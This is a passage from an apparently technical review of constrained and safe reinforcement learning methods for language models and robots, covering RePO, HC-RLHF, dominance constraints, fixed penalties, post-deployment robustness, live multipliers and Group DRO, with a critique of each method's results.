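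In practice, RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains the model on reward alone for the safe ones and on PPO-Lagrangian's combined score, (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), for the unsafe ones. The cost advantage A_c measures a response's cost relative to the expected cost, so an unsafe response with a cost of 3 becomes more likely if the expected cost was 8, other things being equal.

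The table gives the results for Alpaca-7B and for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned to follow instructions. The cost model scored responses to prompts from the Safe RLHF test data. GPT-4o judged responses to a different set of 518 prompts, most of them from collections of unsafe or hateful requests.

| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
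|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Safe RLHF rows, safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. Alpaca's average cost ended 12.5 below the limit, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. For Llama, 23% were unsafe. RePO reduced both percentages, but GPT-4o still judged more than a quarter of its responses to the harder prompts unsafe.

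RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that alone. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was Beaver-v1, from the first training round. For Llama, RePO used a policy learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. RePO also multiplied the reward term by 0.05 and the cost term by 1, a scaling that doesn't appear among the Safe RLHF settings. With λ at its starting value of 1, a unit of cost in an unsafe response counted 20 times as much as a unit of reward. Some of the gain may come from this heavier weight on cost.

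### A bound on the chance of failure

RePO gives no assurance about the finished model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one by testing the model on held-out prompts and withholding it if it fails. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a class of algorithms that may return "no solution found" instead of a model. If τ is the limit on average cost, the aim is

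Pr(the algorithm returns a model with J_C(π) > τ) ≤ δ,

where the developer chooses δ, for example 0.1.

HC-RLHF first divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set. After training, the model answers the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. If their mean cost is C̄ and their standard deviation is s, the model passes when

C̄ + t·s/√m ≤ τ,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. The left side is an upper confidence bound: for a fixed model, it falls below the true average cost at most 10% of the time. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the sample average has to be about 0.2 below the limit.

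A model trained to sit exactly at the limit would usually fail this test, so HC-RLHF trains against a more pessimistic constraint,

C̄ + K·s ≤ τ,

and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier. K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the safety set, and Chittepu and colleagues enlarge it because training compares many candidate policies on the same data. With their scaling factors, batches of 128 and 4,000 test prompts, K would be about 0.5. A model whose costs have a standard deviation of 10 must then reach an average of −5 in training to satisfy a limit of zero.

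The training constraint discourages some offsetting of unsafe responses with very safe ones, because a wide spread of costs raises the bound. A model that scores −10 on half its responses and +5 on the other half has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. With K = 0.5, its bound is +1.25, so it fails the training constraint. But on 4,000 held-out prompts, the same model gets an upper bound of about −2.35 and passes. The guarantee covers only average cost, so a certified model may still give an unsafe response half the time.

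The test examines the particular model that training produced, so the proof holds even if the game between policy and multiplier never settles. A developer could apply the same test after Safe RLHF or any other method. The proof assumes that the test prompts are drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in use, and that the mean cost across them is normally distributed. The normal approximation is usually reasonable with thousands of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded costs instead of normality. They acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken if users' prompts change.

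The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, but it doesn't limit what fraction of the returned models are unsafe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, up to 10% of runs could pass the test, and every model that passed would be unsafe. If a developer tested ten such models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 65%.

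To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with δ = 0.1, a limit of zero and 1,000 resampled training examples per run. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10% and the runs were independent, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. However, all 30 models passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

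They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five. Much of this difference may come from the safety margin in HC-RLHF's training constraint. A developer could give Safe RLHF a similar margin by training it with a lower limit than the one it has to meet.

On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%. A stricter limit can't by itself raise the highest attainable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from some other difference between the training runs.

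### Comparing whole cost distributions

A developer who cares about the worst responses can constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median cost and Q(0.9) is where the worst tenth begins. One model's costs are lower than another's in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its Q(q) is no higher for every q.

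Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build this comparison into training. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the policy with the reference model from before reinforcement learning. It requires

∫₀¹ w(q)·max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the improvements over the reference model, and κ is the required total. The weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts. Putting all the weight on q above 0.9 gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst tenth of responses. Other weights can emphasize high costs without ignoring the rest.

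A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, but the policy needs a gradient for each quantile. Chittepu and colleagues get one by treating the integral as an optimal transport problem, the problem of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. They add an entropy term to make the solution smooth. During training, a response receives a bonus for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed.

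Let ρ(π) be the weighted average of the quantiles Q_π(q), which is the plain average cost if the weights are equal. If I is the weighted total of the improvements and D the weighted total of the places where the policy is worse than the reference, then

ρ(π_ref) − ρ(π) = I − D ≥ κ − D.

The risk therefore falls by at least κ if D is zero. But the constraint applies only to I, so D can be positive, and lower costs on some responses can again offset higher costs on others. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 5. A new model that lowers the first half to −30 and raises the second half to 10 has I = 15 and D = 2.5. It satisfies a requirement of κ = 10 even though the cost of its unsafe responses has doubled. If all the weight were on the worst tenth, I would be zero and the model would fail the requirement.

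The exact formula also provides no gradient for improving a quantile where the policy is already worse than the reference, because max(0, Q_ref − Q_π) is flat there. Smoothing may change this somewhat, and Chittepu and colleagues report that D typically approaches zero late in training. Even with full dominance, the guarantee is relative to the reference model. For example, if every cost falls by 10, a response with a cost of 15 still has a cost of 5.

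They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs each and κ = 10. Since the reference model's average cost was about zero, they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 for comparison. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Equal weights, which correspond to ordinary stochastic dominance, did no better, at 92%. The single-quantile weighting reached 88%, and its results varied widely between runs. The other five, which all emphasize high costs, ranged from 94% to 97%, with CVaR the highest.

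CVaR had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst tenth of responses, which shows that averages and tails can move in opposite directions. Its responses won fewer comparisons on reward, whereas four of the weightings, including the equal one, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The evidence therefore supports putting more weight on the worst responses, but gives little reason to think that unweighted dominance is better than limiting the average.

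### When safe responses get unsafe scores

All these constraints rely on the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that pairwise comparisons can distort that model. If annotators compare two safe responses and mark one as slightly more harmful, training raises that response's score relative to the other, possibly above zero. Safe RLHF's safe and harmful labels are supposed to prevent this, but k responses to a prompt allow k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels as k grows.

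Their example has two safe responses. The safer one has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has an unknown cost C. With n comparisons and k labels, C minimizes

−n·log σ(C + 0.9) − k·log σ(−C).

The first term pushes C up and the second pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n/k = σ(C)·(1 + e^(C + 0.9)).

At C = 0, the right side is about 1.73, so the safe response gets a positive cost whenever there are more than 1.73 comparisons per label. Five responses allow ten comparisons, or two per label, which makes C about 0.1.

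Safe RLHF's loss differs from this calculation because it includes a label term for both responses in every pair. Each comparison that pushes C up therefore comes with a label term that pushes it down, so n/k is always 1. This gives C = −0.45, halfway between zero and the safer response's cost, and C stays on the safe side however many comparisons there are. The example also depends on fixing the other cost at −0.9. If both scores can move, costs of −4 and −2 comfortably satisfy the ranking and both labels. The number of comparisons alone doesn't cause errors, though inconsistent annotators or a limited network still can.

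The objection applies more strongly to HC-RLHF and RAD, whose cost models learn from comparisons without safety labels. The zero point of their costs is therefore arbitrary, and HC-RLHF's certificate is only as meaningful as its limit τ. RAD's constraint is less affected because it compares costs with the reference model's, and adding the same constant to every cost leaves the difference unchanged. But the shares of safe responses that RAD reports do depend on the zero point.

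Pandit and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses but accepted only 44 of the 466 safe ones. It seemed to react to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", even in a refusal. Its accuracy was 57.8%, far below what Dai and colleagues reported in any round.

They also found that, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of Safe RLHF's own responses safe. This is just as hard to reconcile with earlier work, because Peng and colleagues found that 90.58% of Beaver-v1's responses were safe. The prompts differed, but a gap this large could also come from a different model version or a different cutoff between safe and unsafe scores.

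Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labeled safe or unsafe. The same kind of classifier, trained instead on the Safe RLHF data, accepted 444 of the 466 safe responses and flagged 526 of the 534 unsafe ones. It outputs the probability that a response is unsafe, which also limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average, because no score can fall below zero. If the average probability is 0.1, at most 20% of responses can score 0.5 or more.

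### A fixed penalty on violations

Certifiable Safe RLHF also drops the learned multiplier. It maximizes

J_R(π) − λ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

with a fixed λ, plus the usual KL penalty. This penalty is zero whenever the average cost is within the limit, unlike a fixed weighted sum, which keeps rewarding lower costs. In the example of the shortcut and the detour, no fixed weight on cost reliably produced the best policy. A fixed penalty on the excess does, for any weight above 0.2. At a weight of 0.3, the even split scores 15, always taking the shortcut scores 20 − 0.3 × 25 = 12.5, and always taking the detour scores 10.

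This method averages the costs before taking the maximum with zero, whereas RePO takes the maximum for each response and then averages. With a limit of zero and costs of −10 and +5, RePO counts the −10 as zero and penalizes an average of 2.5, while this method gets an average of −2.5 and applies no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint applies to the expected cost. They argue that enforcing it for every response would mean optimizing against the single worst violation, which they call brittle. RePO avoids that problem by averaging the positive costs.

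The word "certifiable" is based on a theorem. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, then the best policy for the penalized objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The proof is by contradiction. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores less than R_max − λε, which is at most zero. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score is its expected reward. If that reward is zero or more, the violating policy can't be optimal. The theorem omits the condition that this reward is nonnegative, and without it the same argument requires λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

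The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. Pandit and colleagues used λ = 20 and clipped reward scores at 50. With R_max = 50, ε is 2.5, which guarantees nothing because the cost can't exceed 1. Real rewards may be much smaller, but keeping the excess within 0.05 at λ = 20 would require R_max to be at most 1. They concede using a "fixed moderate λ" and not relying on R_max. The theorem also applies only to the true optimum, which PPO isn't guaranteed to find.

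The limit used in the experiments is also unclear. The published settings give d as −0.4 and −0.5, but the minus signs more likely reflect a different convention, with actual limits of 0.4 and 0.5. If the limits really were negative, the penalty would stay on permanently, because a probability is never negative, and the method would reduce to a fixed weighted sum. Even a limit of 0.4 would allow a model to give plainly unsafe responses 40% of the time, as long as the rest were perfectly safe.

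Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trying several values. When they let it vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) remained unsafe. A fixed λ of 30 moved all responses into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful. In theory, once λ is high enough, raising it further shouldn't change the best policy, just as every weight above 0.2 gives the same answer at the fork. The loss of helpfulness suggests that training was not finding that policy. This may be because the algorithm estimates average cost from small batches, so a batch with unusually high cost can trigger the penalty even when the model is within its limit.

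To separate the effects of the cost model and the penalty, they trained four policies and had people judge the responses to prompts from their own evaluation set.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
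| New classifier | Fixed penalty on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new classifier alone helped more than the new penalty alone, and together they helped far more than the sum of their separate effects. Part of the reason may be that a cost between 0 and 1 produces much smaller violations than Safe RLHF's unbounded scores, so a multiplier with the old step size would rise slowly. If Pandit and colleagues didn't retune it, the third row underestimates what a learned multiplier can do. The comparison also covers only finished models, so it can't confirm their claim that a fixed penalty makes training more stable. The penalty has no multiplier to lag behind the policy, but it switches fully on or off whenever a batch crosses the limit, which could also cause fluctuations.

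The same penalty works on single responses if the developer applies it when the model is used. The model writes ten responses to a prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest r − λ·max(0, C − d). Finding the best of ten is easy, so the method doesn't depend on training reaching the optimum, but it still needs a large enough λ and an accurate cost model. In a test on 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF.

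Ramirez and colleagues' argument for constraints over fixed penalties conflicts less with Pandit and colleagues' position than it might seem. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations of a limit, and their proof that fixed weights can miss the solution doesn't apply to such methods. Their concern about hidden relaxation also applies less here, because the limit d remains part of the stated problem.

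Ramirez and colleagues' objection to the effort of tuning does apply here. Pandit and colleagues had to train with several values of λ and then choose between safety and helpfulness. A learned multiplier is meant to avoid this trial and error. In Ramirez and colleagues' classification task, it also gave better accuracy, 84% compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. However, that experiment used an ordinary weighted sum, so it doesn't show how well a penalty on the excess would have worked. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that damping a learned multiplier requires some tuning.

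Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. They warn that a model trained with a fixed penalty may still produce a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness. A learned multiplier allows the same trade-off when it is attached to the average cost, as Beaver-v1's results show, because a limit on the average doesn't require every response to be safe.

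## What happens to the limit after training ends

Developers normally discard the multiplier λ when training ends and ship only the policy. During training, the algorithm keeps measuring the cost and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. After release, the policy's weights no longer change, and nothing corrects it if the cost rises. The shipped policy is also a single iterate, which may break the limit even if the average over training met it. Training also measured the cost only with the sensors, surroundings or prompts used at the time, which may differ after release.

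For the robot choosing between the shortcut and the detour, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time, for an expected cost of 25, exactly the limit. Suppose that more hazards appear after release and the shortcut's cost rises from 50 to 60. Successful retraining would reduce the shortcut's share to 25/60, or about 42% of trips. Without retraining, the robot still takes the shortcut half the time, so its expected cost rises to 30, above the limit.

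A perfectly solved game leaves no margin for changes after training. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which breaking the limit would earn more reward. They prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the best permitted policy in these tasks has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, so any increase in that cost breaks the limit.

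### Robots with disturbed sensors

Liu and colleagues trained three simulated robots (Car, Drone and Ant) with PPO-Lagrangian and a PID-controlled multiplier. In the Run task, the robots earn reward for speed but incur costs for moving too fast or crossing a boundary. In the Circle task, they earn reward for following a large circle but must stay inside a smaller area.

The researchers then altered the policy's observations, as a sensor error would, without changing the robot's real position or the physics. Each number in an observation could shift by at most 0.05 for Car and 0.025 for the other robots. They chose some disturbances to maximize cost and others to maximize reward. Maximizing reward is dangerous because any policy that gets more reward than the best permitted one must break the limit. A developer who monitors only reward could also miss the damage.

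The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the policy on disturbed observations. "Worst cost" is the highest average cost under three kinds of deliberate disturbance.

| Robot and task | Ordinary: reward, undisturbed | Ordinary: cost, undisturbed | Ordinary: worst cost | Adversarial: reward, undisturbed | Adversarial: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 0.2 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.0 |
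| Drone, Run | 346 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 1.3 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 89.2 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 29.0 | 358 | 6.8 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 80.6 | 123 | 5.7 |

In Car's Run task, the reward rose from 561 to 625 while the cost rose from almost zero to 184. These are worst cases, and an ordinary sensor fault may do much less harm. A weaker disturbance, designed to change the robot's actions as much as possible in risky places, raised Car's cost in the same task to only 3.7.

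Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the cost under disturbance, based on the size of the disturbance and how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations. The bound is very loose for long tasks. If the disturbance is 0.05, the discount factor is 0.99, each step costs at most 1 and the action probabilities change no more than the observations do, the bound is more than 20,000, although the discounted total cost can never exceed 100.

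Adversarial training adds a third player to the game. The policy maximizes reward, the multiplier enforces the limit on the cost under disturbance, and an adversary picks the disturbance. Liu and colleagues increased the disturbance gradually, because a strong adversary at the start can prevent the robot from exploring. The version in the table, trained against reward-maximizing disturbances, greatly reduced the worst cost in every task, but it also reduced the reward earned without disturbances by between 11% and 49%. Training with random noise did not work as well, and in Car's Run task the worst cost was still 184.

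A policy that meets the limit against the most costly disturbance of a given size meets it against every disturbance of that size, but the adversary may miss the worst case because it searches with gradients and a learned estimate of future cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that policies trained against such an adversary withstood random disturbances much better than ordinary policies did, but still had costs of 65 to 72 in the Car robot's Circle task and 108 to 259 in the Drone robot's Run task under a newer attack. The disturbance size was 0.10, two to four times as large as in Liu and colleagues' tests of these robots, which may partly explain the failure.

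### New patients

A policy can also fail with perfect sensors if the world responds to its actions differently than it did in training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests this with simulated diabetes patients. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals, and the main safety measure is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

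One study trained eight constrained algorithms for three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups, using a single simulated patient for each combination. It then tested the frozen policies on new patients, whose bodies absorbed insulin at different rates and responded to it differently. The policies could not observe these traits directly.

PPO-Lagrangian kept glucose in range 85.3% of the time for the training patients and 75.2% for the new ones, a difference of about 2.4 hours a day. Six other algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. One of them, constrained policy optimization, has no multiplier that carries over between updates, so the problem isn't specific to Lagrangian training. The eighth algorithm did badly with both groups. Training on one patient is a severe test, and more varied training would probably narrow the gap. The test episodes also lasted seven days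 instead of one, which may explain part of the drop.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's actions during use. A separate network forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely recommendations, and the shield lowers the probability of those forecast to take glucose out of the safe range. With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range rose by 8 percentage points for type 1 diabetes, 14 for type 2 with an insulin pump and 4 for type 2 without a pump. In the last group, glucose levels also became more variable.

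The shield has its own guarantee. For example, if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than a chosen margin at most 5% of the time, an action that passes the check leads to dangerously low glucose at most 5% of the time over the forecast period. The guarantee doesn't cover everything the system does, because the shield only makes rejected actions less likely and suspends its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors made it overreact.

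### Unfamiliar and hostile prompts

For a chatbot, the average cost depends on what users ask. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −6 for ordinary prompts and +8 for hostile ones. If 10% of the training prompts are hostile, the overall average is −4.6, which meets a limit of −3. If half of the prompts after release are hostile, the same model averages +1, which exceeds the limit. Because the limit applied only to the overall average, training could meet it without making the responses to hostile prompts safe.

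Peng and colleagues' results suggest how much protection can shrink on other prompts. Safe RLHF cut the unsafe share of Alpaca-7B's responses about sixfold on the Safe RLHF test prompts, but by only about a third on their harder set. Some of the gap may come from using different judges. A cost model scored the responses to the first set and GPT-4o scored those to the second, and Safe RLHF's cost models were less accurate once the data included prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

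Adding successful attacks to the training data between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did, helps against the kinds of attack developers already know about but gives no assurance about new ones. Joint training against an attacker model automates this process.

Chua, Wang and Yao are more optimistic in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025). They argue that jailbreaks work less well against models trained under explicit constraints, and that constraints learned from good and bad examples should carry over to new conditions. Their evidence is a small experiment with a text-based navigation game, in which their agent committed fewer violations after the danger zones moved. This result does not show that a chatbot trained under a harm limit will resist hostile users.

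### A policy that takes the multiplier as an input

Developers can also keep adjusting λ after release. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this by making λ part of the state, so the policy chooses each action based on both the situation and the current λ. During training, they sample many values of λ, without applying multiplier updates, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to teach one network how to act for each.

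The agent begins updating λ when it is deployed. λ starts at zero, and at regular intervals the agent applies the usual update rule to the cost it has just measured.

At the fork, such an agent takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.2 and the detour when it is above. Suppose it updates λ after each trip, with a step size of η and a limit of 25 per trip. If the shortcut's cost rises to 60 after release, each shortcut raises λ by 35η and each detour lowers it by 25η. Over many trips these changes have to balance, so the agent takes the shortcut on 25/60 of its trips, and the average cost returns to 25. The policy needs no retraining, even though it was trained when the shortcut cost 50.

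Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method in a simulated area with four regions, where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. An agent could instead continue ordinary primal-dual training during use, but it would respond more slowly. In the simpler task with three regions, the primal-dual policy had to relearn what to do, so it changed its behavior about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier indicated that it should. The violation grew in the meantime.

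The theorem behind the method guarantees that long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. It assumes that some policy meets them with room to spare and that the agent has learned the best policy for every λ. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular hour or trip. During use, the agent must also measure whatever each requirement limits, which is easy for a count of collisions and harder for something that depends on human judgment.

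*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter earlier design in which the state records how much of the cost budget remains, and the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent overspends. That design aims to meet the limit in every run. The 2026 method replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one. This makes it possible to bound regret and total violation, but the method no longer aims to prevent all overspending.

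### Updating the price between episodes

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies a live multiplier to an agent that faces a new task after training. The agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its weights stay fixed, and it adapts by taking the record of its earlier attempts as input. The researchers trained it to imitate a teacher that searches for a hidden task and then performs it within a cost budget.

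Their method, A-Lag, gives the network a second output, ĉ, which predicts the immediate cost of each action. During use, the program multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. λ starts at zero, and after each episode the program computes

new λ = λ + η(episode cost − budget)/B_max,

where B_max is the largest budget in the training range, and keeps the result between zero and a preset maximum.

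In one task, where the agent looks for a hidden goal in a grid with hidden obstacles, η is 1 and B_max is 15. If the budget is 6 and the first episode has a cost of 9, λ rises to 0.2. If two actions were equally likely before this change, the one with a predicted cost 1 unit higher falls from a probability of 50% to 45%.

The other tasks use two navigating robots, which can't sense a hazard until they touch it, and two running robots with a hidden speed limit. The table gives the share of episodes that went over budget and the excess cost, which is the average amount over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero. The researchers had used training tasks to choose the fixed λ for each task.

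| Task | Over budget, λ = 0 | Over budget, fixed λ | Over budget, updated λ | Excess cost, fixed λ | Excess cost, updated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 20.9% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Point robot, Goal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.43 | 3.88 |
| Car robot, Goal | 20.1% | 18.7% | 16.4% | 5.06 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 18.2% | 18.0% | 15.8% | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Ant, speed limit | 21.0% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 1.78 | 2.23 |

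Updating λ reduced the share of episodes over budget in three tasks, made no difference in one and increased it for Ant. Some of the improvement may come from a larger penalty rather than from the updates. For the Car robot and HalfCheetah, the fixed λ was only 0.3, while the updated one peaked at an average of 2.5 or more. In the grid, where the two values were similar, updating λ reduced the share by only one percentage point. The Car robot reached its goal in 46% of the final episodes with the updated λ, compared with 48% with the fixed one.

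Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action if the record of earlier attempts stays the same. The actual cost of an episode can still rise, because different actions lead to different situations and ĉ predicts cost only one step ahead. In the Ant task, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average overshoot in those episodes rose from 7 to about 12.

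A-Lag doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget. The first episode has no penalty, and λ can rise only after an episode has gone over budget. This delay may be acceptable if the early violations are minor, but not if the first one could be catastrophic.

### Choosing among finished responses

Developers can apply λ without changing the language model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have the model write 20 responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest r − λC. Their method, LARA, calculates λ from the cost limit. Pandit and colleagues used a similar selection step, but with a penalty they had set in advance.

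The calculation starts from the same dual function as the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, in which the KL penalty leaves λ as the only unknown. The slope of the dual function at any λ is

d − (expected cost of the best policy for that λ).

This expected cost never rises as λ increases, so binary search can find the right value by trying a higher λ when the cost is above the limit and a lower one when it is below. Chittepu and colleagues ran the search on 20 stored responses to each of 2,000 prompts. To allow for an unrepresentative sample, they repeated it on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results.

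The table shows the outcome for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Cost limit | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The selected responses met every limit that had a solution. The theory doesn't fully guarantee this result, because it describes random sampling from a reweighted distribution, while the program always picks the top response. Even a λ above 17 lowered the average cost by only about 1 compared with no penalty, and selection couldn't meet a limit of −5. The program can only choose among the 20 responses the model wrote, so if all of them are harmful, it returns a harmful one.

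Reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored responses to 1,024 test prompts. By these scores, selection with λ = 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2 made little difference to the helpfulness or harmlessness ratings.

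Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, which suggests that it was largely rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the small change in cost may also reflect differences that matter little outside the cost models.

LARA limits only the average cost, and its λ stays fixed during use. The calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the experiments don't show whether the limit would hold for a different group of users. If the prompts change, developers can update λ without retraining the model by collecting responses to the new prompts and repeating the search.

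## Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also prepare for changing inputs before release by training a model so that no change in the mixture of inputs does much damage. If training had brought the earlier chatbot's average cost below the limit for ordinary prompts and for hostile prompts separately, the average would have stayed below the limit for any mixture of the two.

Group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimization, applies this idea to a model's losses. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the adversary chooses how much weight each group gets. Versions of the method already existed, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use it with large neural networks. Most later work builds on that paper.

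Suppose 95% of the training examples belong to group A, with an average loss of 0.1, and 5% belong to group B, with an average loss of 0.9. The overall average is only 0.14, despite B's high loss. Ordinary training minimizes this average, which gives little weight to B's loss. Halving A's loss lowers the average by 0.0475, while eliminating B's loss lowers it by only 0.045.

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, and let q_g be the adversary's weight on that group. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The game is

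min over θ, max over q, of Σ q_g·L_g(θ).

The adversary's best reply is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model player minimizes the worst group's loss. The solution also protects against every other mixture of the same groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which each group of patients has had a different combination of tests. The groups' proportions in the training data reflect which tests doctors happened to order, and these proportions may change as clinical practice does.

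### The adversary's exponential update

An adversary that always picked the worst group could make training swing from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier algorithm that did this. Their adversary changes its weights gradually, multiplying each group's weight by exp(η_q × the group's loss), then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

In the example, suppose A and B start with equal weights and the step size η_q is 1. The factors are e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 for A and e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 for B, so the new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, B's weight would reach 0.83 after the second update and 0.98 after the fifth.

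The full algorithm estimates these losses from one example at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × the loss on that example).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move the model's parameters by −η_θ·q_g times the gradient of the loss on that example.

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches and added momentum to the model's updates. Their training took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

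Their convergence proof requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters. It also needs bounds on the loss (B_ℓ), the size of its gradient (B_∇) and the size of the parameters (B_Θ). With m groups and T rounds, the expected gap between the average iterate's worst-group loss and the best attainable one is at most

2m·√(10(B_Θ²·B_∇² + B_ℓ²·log m)/T).

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 153,000 rounds. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, and the guarantee covers only the average iterate.

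### Perfect training scores and failing groups

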